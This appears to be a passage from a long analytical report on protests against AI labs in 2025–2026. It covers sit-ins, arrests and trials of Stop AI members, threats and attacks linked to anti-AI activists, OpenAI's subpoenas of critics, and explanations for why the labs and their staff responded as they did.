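The Sunrise Movement, one of the organisers, said that there were 13 arrests after two hours at that August's student occupation in Washington (Common Dreams, 2026). More than half of the group avoided arrest. Khan (2026) reports in *AI Safety Protester Jailed* that the arrests were for unlawful entry. Raya Gupta, a student organiser, said that her friends "chose to risk arrest", so the number of arrests is a poor measure of how harshly the students were treated.

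#### The sit-in of 19 November 2026

The sit-in at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters began around noon on the company's first day of trading. Dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway, and private security guards tried to persuade them to leave, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). The guards failed, and police came and made arrests at about 2:30 p.m.

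Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, one of the people blocking the entrance, justified the sit-in by saying, "This is a crime scene." She thought that Anthropic was the company closest to recursive self-improvement and that nonviolent direct action had become necessary.

Pho saw at least four people in handcuffs. Officers then formed a wall in front of the door, but Stop AI members kept holding signs and pacing around the building. According to Pho, Lieutenant Mark Moreno said police would give the four, including Reichstadter, a ticket and a court date and then release them. The police department would not confirm the number of arrests or the charges.

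Dozens of people had blocked the doorway and police arrested about four, so most of the others must have moved or stopped blocking it before the police reached them. The crowd was much smaller by then. The company's front door stayed blocked for two and a half hours on the day of its share sale, which suggests that nobody was in a hurry to use force.

| Protest | First attempt to move people | Who called the police | Time until arrests | Arrests | Source |
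|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, San Francisco, 22 Feb 2025 | Police offered the public pavement | OpenAI | Not reported | Three | San Francisco District Attorney; Fox LA |
| OpenAI, Washington, 10 Aug 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Two hours | 13 of more than 30 | Common Dreams |
| Anthropic, New York, 9 Nov 2026 | Police gave a warning by megaphone | Not reported | Not reported; police came after about 15 minutes | Five of about a dozen inside | Pak |
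| Anthropic, San Francisco, 19 Nov 2026 | Private guards asked people to leave | Not reported | About two and a half hours | About four of dozens | Focal News; Pho |

OpenAI is the only lab known to have called the police to one of these protests itself. Anthropic may have done so in November 2026, but its guards or the buildings' owners could have made the calls instead.

### The blockades at OpenAI and the subpoena

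OpenAI's dispute with Stop AI has lasted longer than any of these sit-ins. According to KQED, Stop AI members first blocked OpenAI's doors in October 2024 and already faced charges over that year's protests when they returned with a chain in February 2025. According to Koch (2026), police arrested Reichstadter twice for protesting on OpenAI's San Francisco campus, and a judge then ordered him to stay away.

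On 22 February 2025, OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the people at its front door. This was an ordinary request, because a chained door is dangerous for any guard or cleaner who needs to get out, even when the offices are closed. The officers offered to let the protesters move to the pavement, but they declined, and Fox LA reported three arrests for trespassing.

Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Sam Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn with misdemeanours. Kaufmyn had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. All three admitted blocking OpenAI's business. They wanted a trial so that a jury would hear about the danger of extinction. Kaufmyn planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses an illegal act done to prevent a more serious harm.

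The defence wanted Sam Altman as a witness because he had spoken about the danger of AI himself. He had once described the worst outcome as "lights out for all of us", which Kaufmyn cited as one of her reasons for the blockade. On 3 November 2025, a man served Altman with a subpoena to testify during his public conversation with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at a San Francisco theatre. Stop AI said the man was its public defender, WIRED reported. The encounter quickly went viral, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*.

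Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the judge who would hear the trial, and the court quashed it that December. Kaufmyn's team hoped to issue the subpoena again, but there is no sign that Altman testified.

The subpoena of Altman was the protesters' only attempt to compel a chief executive to answer them, and it failed. This is weak evidence about Altman in particular, because most executives would fight a summons to a trespassing trial and, as far as anyone has reported, he had not witnessed the blockade. His testimony would have mattered only if the court had let the defendants argue that AI was dangerous enough to justify chaining a door.

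### The lockdown of 21 November 2025

The defendants had a court hearing on 21 November. Reichstadter and Kaufmyn attended, and KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) has a photograph of them outside the courthouse. Kirchner did not appear, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

According to Stop AI, Kirchner had assaulted another member earlier that week after the member refused to give him access to the group's money. Goldman later identified the member as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. Kirchner had also renounced nonviolence, and the member feared he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. Stop AI said it blocked his access to the money, told the police about its fears and expelled him.

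The group's members met Kirchner later on the day of the alleged assault. They said he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done, and that they did not think he was an immediate threat. They were still in touch with him on Thursday evening. On Friday morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty.

Just before 11 a.m. that Friday, San Francisco police received a 911 call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. WIRED heard a police radio recording that included the suspect's name and an allegation that he might have bought weapons to attack other OpenAI sites. Callers told police that he had threatened to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices, according to Goldman.

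OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside that afternoon. A member of the communications team identified the man by name on Slack and wrote that he "has expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and that he had been at the company's San Francisco offices before. The team also posted three pictures of him.

A senior member of OpenAI's security team later wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity", but that the company was taking precautions while it assessed the situation. Employees were to remove their badges when leaving the building and avoid wearing clothes with the OpenAI logo. This was sensible advice, because the company did not know where the man was and he could have identified employees to attack by their badges.

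The Slack message described the man as being "from StopAI", although Kirchner had posted hours before the lockdown that he had left the group. Stop AI had reported him to the police and said it had also taken steps to warn security staff at the major AI companies. OpenAI employees who read only the message could easily have concluded that Stop AI was behind the threat. However, the communications team was writing in a hurry and may not have known that he had left.

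Wilkins was more cautious than the police had been on the radio, writing in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* that it was not yet clear whether Kirchner was behind the threats. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. The callers may have known more than the group did, or they may have reported a general fear about Kirchner as a definite plan.

The investigation has had no reported result. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quoted a report that police were still looking for Kirchner in early December and had warned that he could be armed and dangerous. He had left his phone and laptop behind, and a fellow activist wrote, "I hope he's alive." Nobody in Stop AI had seen him by the following June, when Kaufmyn asked him on a livestream to get in touch. There is no report that he attacked anyone at OpenAI or that police found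 a weapon.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Two weeks after the lockdown, Reichstadter went back to OpenAI despite the court order. He had announced his plan on X the day before. Police arrested him on 4 December, and the jail was holding him without bail the next day. He was not accused of threatening anyone.

The court put off the trial several times, and by the summer of 2026 only Kaufmyn had stood trial in San Francisco. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for the defence. On 9 June the San Francisco District Attorney announced that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty on four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

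District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Kaufmyn's lawyer told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of concerns about free speech (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*).

The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and allowed her to work off her fines with 128 hours of community service. She could have received up to a year, and before the trial she had expected about 30 days. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could still protest within sight of the building, but her lawyer planned to challenge the order.

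Kaufmyn, by then 69, was due to enter jail on 14 August. She may be the first person imprisoned for protesting against the development of AI, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. The human rights group Khan was writing for condemned Kaufmyn's imprisonment as punishment for peaceful protest. She had been peaceful, but the police had offered her a place to protest legally a few feet away, so it is hard to argue that the authorities were trying to silence her.

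The verdict may have helped move Stop AI's protests away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its attention from executives to politicians in San Francisco's City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". But the shift had begun before the judge told her to keep her distance, and Stop AI was protesting at a lab again by November.

No outlet seems to have reported how the case against Reichstadter ended. Koch writes that Reichstadter pleaded guilty to unlawful entry and received a suspended 90-day sentence, but the article is about Reichstadter's protest against the war in Iran on a Washington bridge, so the plea probably comes from a case in Washington.

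### The attacks of April 2026

On 10 April 2026, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair, according to Fortune (2026). Goldman reported that he had also threatened to burn the building. The headquarters is about three miles from the house, according to Common Dreams.

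Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, which under US federal law can include a firebomb. Officials said he was carrying a document opposing AI and the executives of several AI companies, according to Fortune (2026).

Two days later, police arrested two people in their twenties over a possible shooting from a car near Altman's house. The police gave no motive and did not mention Altman in their press release, so there is no good reason to count this as an attack by opponents of AI, even though the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026) presented him as the target.

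Altman replied to the firebombing with a public statement and the family photograph meant to discourage the next attacker.

#### How the groups responded

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had used both groups' public forums. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its server over two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. In December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The message looks ominous in hindsight, though someone urging people to write to Congress might have used the same words.

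Stop AI said he had joined its forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone gave him a firm "yes". Both groups had an obvious interest in playing down their connection with him, though they published details that were awkward for them.

PauseAI US requires its volunteers to sign an agreement to follow the law and remain nonviolent. After the lockdown, partly to avoid being blamed for Kirchner, it pointed out that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding.

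Stop AI reported one of its founders to the police, which is much stronger evidence of its commitment to nonviolence than a press release. But it chose its words less well, ending its statement about him with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One commenter in a forum thread that reproduced WIRED's report thought this was really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared he might attack them.

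Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of these groups, thinks that rejecting violence is not enough. She told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence, and that the lockdown was a warning sign. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, answered that people who want to destroy technology by force are clearly different from those who want regulation or a pause. He thought it wrong to blame the violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

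Weiss-Blatt could be right about Moreno-Gama, whose document reportedly warned of human extinction. But people who believe AI might kill everyone can hardly be expected to stay quiet about it, and Moreno-Gama could have heard the same warning from Altman or Anthropic's staff. The groups have more control over whether they tolerate talk of violence, and they say they don't tolerate it.

The authorities also treated the peaceful protesters and the alleged attacker differently. Kaufmyn faced misdemeanour charges in a local court and served about a week, while Moreno-Gama faced federal explosives charges. OpenAI does not seem to have explained publicly how it distinguishes peaceful protest from a threat, but hundreds of people could still march past its offices three months after the firebombing.

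Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that the attack made peaceful organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". That may work for some people, but if the charges against Moreno-Gama are true, it evidently wasn't enough for him, since he had found both groups months before the attack.

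## Why the labs and their staff responded as they did

Five explanations account for most of what the labs and their staff did. More than one can be true at once, since the same company may have a nervous press office and an engineer who finds hunger strikes manipulative. But the explanations predict different behaviour in some situations, a few of which have occurred.

### Five explanations

Ordinary corporate caution would make any large company slow to answer a few dozen protesters outside its office, because a reply gives them publicity and may encourage the next protest. If caution fully explains the labs' response, a bank or an oil company would have responded the same way, with bland statements, unanswered emails, and employees who leave public comment to the press office.

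Fear for physical safety is also reasonable, because employees can't tell by looking whether a stranger at the door is harmless. This fear would make staff avoid protesters in person and hide their names, especially after a threat like the one that led to OpenAI's lockdown, but it gives a company little reason not to answer protesters in writing.

Some employees may agree that AI could kill everyone but believe that working inside a lab makes this less likely. They would therefore have no reason to oppose protesters or join them. If this explanation is right, these employees will talk frankly about the danger. They will also argue with their managers, since that is much of their reason for working there.

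Employees may also avoid asking whether their work is wrong, perhaps without noticing, because the question is painful when their salary, shares and self-respect depend on that work. If so, they would avoid the subject even when they faced no penalty for discussing it, and those with the most to lose would avoid it most.

Finally, the labs and their staff may think the protesters are wrong, or that their tactics do harm. The acquaintance who advised Michaël Trazzi before his fast argued that DeepMind had no reason to give in if he wasn't willing to die, and should ignore him even if he was, in which case the world would lose someone who could have done more good alive. A commenter in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* suggested, cynically by their own account, that such a fast might also be a way to show loyalty to other AI safety radicals. If the labs object to the tactics,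 we would expect them to treat critics better when they raise the same concerns in a conventional way.

### An employee who walks past

An engineer who walked past Guido Reichstadter while he was fasting outside Anthropic in September 2025 could have had many reasons for not speaking to him. She may have been late for a meeting, afraid of him, or following company advice to leave protesters alone. She may have agreed with him and been on her way to work on the problem, or she may have looked away because his sign made her feel guilty. She may also have thought that fasting was a form of blackmail and that she shouldn't reward it.

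Her silence is weak evidence that she is avoiding the question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of employees who are avoiding the question would walk past, and so would 90% of those who agree with the protester but prefer to work from inside. An observer who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should raise the chance of avoidance only from 50% to about 51%, which is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90).

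If she had stopped to talk, the observer would have learned more. Under the same assumptions, 10% of the employees who prefer to work from inside would stop, compared with 5% of those avoiding the question, so the chance that she belonged to the first group would rise from 50% to about 67%. The few reported conversations are therefore better evidence about the labs' culture than the sight of employees looking away, even though most of the reports come from protesters.

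### How companies usually treat activists

Research on boycotts suggests how cautious companies ordinarily respond to activists. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts that activists announced against publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. After a boycott began, the companies made more "prosocial claims", or public statements about the good they do for society. Such claims dilute the bad publicity without conceding anything or even acknowledging the activists. A direct defence is riskier because it can make the accusation look worth answering.

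DeepMind's general statement to The Verge about the London fasts fits this pattern closely. Such statements are easy to miss, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) later reported that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had responded to the hunger strikes.

Anthropic's silence is harder to explain. McDonnell and King found that companies with good reputations generally increased their prosocial claims more after a boycott than other companies did. But those that had built their reputations partly on such claims tended to feel protected and were less likely to respond. Anthropic matches that description well. However, because the theory can explain both a statement and silence, either one is only weak evidence for it. Boycotts also threaten a company's sales in a way that a man sitting outside its office does not.

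King and McDonnell also found, in *Good Firms, Good Targets* (2015), that a responsible image attracts activists. They argue that such an image raises expectations, so any lapse is more noticeable and more damaging. Reichstadter's supporter had reasoned similarly about why Anthropic was a good target.

The research also suggests the labs had little commercial reason to give in. Brayden King found that boycotts are more likely to succeed when they get a lot of press, especially if the company already has a damaged reputation and falling sales, according to civilresistance.info. The office protests were small, and Anthropic's sales were growing extremely fast. King has also said that companies facing a boycott might do better to "wait it out", because the public can't pay attention to one controversy for long, according to Northwestern University. A manager who took this advice would have ignored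 the protesters regardless of their cause.

But King said on a Kellogg Insight podcast that companies tend to speak up on issues that match their own and their employees' values. The danger of AI is one of those issues for Anthropic, which talks about it often. Corporate caution can explain why Anthropic didn't answer the protesters outside its office, but most companies would also have avoided talking about the danger of AI.

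### What the share-sale rules could explain

Anthropic had another reason for caution in November 2026. American law limits what a company can say while it is first selling shares to the public. It may not make written offers until it has filed a registration statement, a detailed disclosure for investors, that includes a price range. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, interprets "offer" very broadly. According to Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), even positive remarks about a company's growth can count, because they might excite investors before they have read about the risks.

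If a company breaks these rules, the SEC can delay the sale, and investors may be able to demand their money back (Pinedo and Browder, 2018, *IPOs, Follow-On Offerings, Road Shows, and Earnings Guidance*). Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total, in a sale that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

Pinedo and Browder recommend that managers say "no comment" when a reporter writing about the sale asks them to confirm something. Even confirming an obvious truth could make it look as if the company had helped with the article. They also advise companies to limit what employees say to the press and on social media.

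These rules could explain some of Anthropic's silences much better than others:

- **The New York sit-in, 9 November.** The protesters wanted Anthropic to cancel the share sale, which was still under way. A reply would have been about the sale itself, so the rules are a good explanation for any silence here.
- **The San Francisco rally, 19 November.** This took place on the first day of trading, and the lawyers' advice would again have been to say as little as possible.
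- **Elliot Callender's fast, from 23 November.** The sale had closed, but a newly listed company has to be careful for another 25 days or more. If it reveals something important that isn't in its prospectus, it has to update its filings. Agreeing to one of Callender's demands could have counted as important. Saying that Anthropic hoped he would stay healthy would not.

The SEC lets companies communicate about matters unrelated to the sale, according to *Quiet Period*, a page on its website for investors. One exemption, in eCFR's *Exemption from sections 2(a)(10) and 5(c) of the Act*, covers factual business information that a company has regularly released before in a similar way. Anthropic had not regularly answered protesters, so a first reply might not have qualified for the exemption, but a short, polite one would probably not have counted as an offer of securities anyway.

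Dario Amodei spoke publicly about AI's dangers. On the first day of trading, he told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose to go at 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. He also said at the Nasdaq exchange that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Eleven days later, he announced the delay in training the next model. If Anthropic's lawyers allowed these statements, they would probably have allowed two sentences about a hunger striker.

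#### Employees and investors

Securities rules may help explain why Anthropic's employees were quieter in November than in September. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon about the danger soon after he resigned on 8 September. Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) but did not file publicly until 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). Pinedo and Browder explain that a company's statements are exempt if it makes them more than 30 days before the public filing and doesn't mention the sale. Hubinger and Marks spoke early enough to meet that deadline, but by the time Coxon returned as a protester on 19 November, they had a much better legal reason to say nothing.

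Callender's main demand was especially awkward for a company with new shareholders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement as its core business plan and claimed that it would lose to its rivals without it. Even a sympathetic reply to a man whose sign told the company to stop might have worried investors. Anthropic was also under attack from prominent supporters of faster AI development, who had accused it of being disingenuous about safety by the time Callender was fasting, Davis reported. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had warned investors its views on safety could bring such a backlash.

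None of this explains why Anthropic didn't immediately answer reporters about Reichstadter's fast in September 2025, nine months before it submitted the draft. Lawyers advise companies to be careful from the first planning meeting, and Anthropic's may have been well before June 2026, but there is no sign that it was planning a sale while Reichstadter was outside.

### Critics who used ordinary channels

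One way to test whether the labs object mainly to the protesters' tactics is to look at how they treat critics who don't protest at their offices. Anthropic has given some of these critics access, including the evaluation group METR, which studied its internal data and reported that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News thought this supported Coxon's concerns. DeepMind also gave a fuller answer to British lawmakers than to PauseAI's mock trial. Both examples fit the idea that labs respond better to criticism from people with expertise or official standing.

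OpenAI's conduct in 2025 suggests the opposite. Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, a California bill requiring frontier labs to be more open about safety. In October, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to weaken the bill. He said the company had used its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to go after critics, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025).

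At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI, including Encode, received subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) from the company, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI's purpose is disputed. It was in a legal fight with Musk and suspected that he was secretly funding its critics, so it might reasonably have wanted to find out whether he was.

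But OpenAI asked for much more than that. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the company wanted to know about every former employee his group had spoken to "and what we said to them", according to Futurism. OpenAI also asked about the group's contacts with congressional offices and potential investors. Johnston wrote that he would have replied "man I wish" if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk was funding him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

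*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called this behaviour "highly unusual" and said that OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics. He can't know what OpenAI's lawyers intended, but if he is right that few companies do this, ordinary corporate caution is a poor explanation. A dislike of disruptive protest doesn't explain it either, because these critics were writing open letters and lobbying for a bill. OpenAI probably sent the subpoenas because it saw organised critics as opponents in a legal and political fight.

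They may also have affected employees who never received one. Anyone at OpenAI thinking of talking to an outside critic now had reason to fear that the company would later demand a record of the conversation.

Blaming OpenAI's staff in general would be a mistake. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes a post in which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, suspects that "almost nobody who works at OpenAI has a clue" about such tactics.

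### When employees object

One employee who did learn about the subpoenas objected publicly. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and said that writing it was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He wrote in a personal capacity, and he also thought OpenAI had a legitimate role in debates about regulation.

Achiam's post is useful evidence because he describes what he risked by speaking. If a senior employee thought that such mild criticism might end his career, junior colleagues may well have kept quiet to protect theirs. He posted it anyway, which is what someone who stays at a lab to improve it should do.

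The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to complain first. But managers listen partly because the people complaining might leave.

This creates a problem for employees who stay at a lab because they believe it would be more dangerous without them. If their managers know they will never resign, the managers can safely ignore them. Hirschman saw something similar among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Someone who thinks that leaving would make matters worse can find a reason to stay however bad things get.

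#### Google's military contracts

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a military AI contract, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and more than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

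Current and former employees told Fortune that they had lost much of their influence since 2018, partly because of layoffs across the industry. Hirschman's account would predict this, since a threat to resign worries a company less when it is already cutting staff.

Some DeepMind workers in London therefore tried to form a union. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed the attempt, but DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. The workers wanted an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. They were also considering research strikes, in which they would stop working on products such as Gemini.

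DeepMind replied that it had "always valued constructive dialogue with employees" and wanted a "positive and successful workplace". It seems to have answered its own researchers in much the same polite, general language it used in its statement about the hunger strikes outside its office, which is good evidence of corporate caution.

The campaign also shows that many lab employees will object publicly when they feel strongly enough. But they may find it easier to oppose military contracts than to agree with protesters that frontier AI itself is wrong, because they can oppose the contracts and still be proud of the rest of their work.

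Anthropic's leaders have sometimes been less cautious than those of an ordinary company. Anthropic refused a similar Pentagon deal, which a company that cared only about avoiding trouble would probably have signed. The Pentagon then told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

### Fear and avoidance

Fear for safety explains OpenAI's lockdown and perhaps why some staff avoided eye contact with protesters. It does not explain well why letters and press requests went unanswered in September 2025, before the lockdown and the attack on Sam Altman's home. Callender reported friendly conversations with Anthropic employees after both events, when fear should have made them rarer.

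Avoidance is the hardest explanation to test because it happens in people's heads. Yoshua Bengio has admitted that he once played down the danger, which shows that avoidance does happen to serious researchers. Marks claims that the most senior employees are the most concerned, which counts against this explanation because they have the most to lose. But a person can admit that AI is dangerous and still avoid asking whether they personally should stop building it.

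Anthropic's share sale may provide a better test of whether money makes people avoid the question. The sale created what Pho called "a whole new crop of paper millionaires" in San Francisco. If money does have this effect, employees with valuable shares should raise fewer objections in 2027 than in the autumn of 2026. The test will be imperfect, because some of the newly rich may find it easier to resign.

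The table compares the five explanations with what the labs and their staff did. "Cannot test" means an explanation makes no clear prediction or the necessary evidence is private.

| Observation | Corporate caution | Fear for safety | Working from inside | Avoidance | Disagreement with protesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee walks past a hunger striker | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
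| Anthropic does not immediately answer reporters, Sept 2025 | Fits | Fails | Cannot test | Cannot test | Fits |
| DeepMind makes a general statement, Sept 2025 | Fits | Cannot test | Cannot test | Cannot test | Cannot test |
| Employees talk with Trazzi and Callender, by the protesters' accounts | Fails | Fails | Fits | Fails | Fits; one employee argued back |
| OpenAI subpoenas nonprofit critics, 2025 | Fails, if the tactic is as unusual as Weissman says | Fails | Cannot test | Cannot test | Fails as an objection to tactics |
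| Achiam criticises the subpoenas, Oct 2025 | Fails | Cannot test | Fits | Fails | Cannot test |
| OpenAI locks down its offices, Nov 2025 | Fits | Fits | Cannot test | Cannot test | Cannot test |
| Google staff oppose military contracts, 2026 | Fails for staff; fits the company's reply | Cannot test | Fits | Cannot test | Cannot test |
| Hubinger and Marks agree with Coxon about the danger, Sept 2026 | Fails | Fails | Fits | Fails on the danger; cannot test on their own part in it | Fails on the danger; cannot test on tactics |
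| Amodei discusses safety but not the protesters, Nov 2026 | Fits his silence on the protesters; fails on the subject | Cannot test | Fits | Fails on the danger | Fits |
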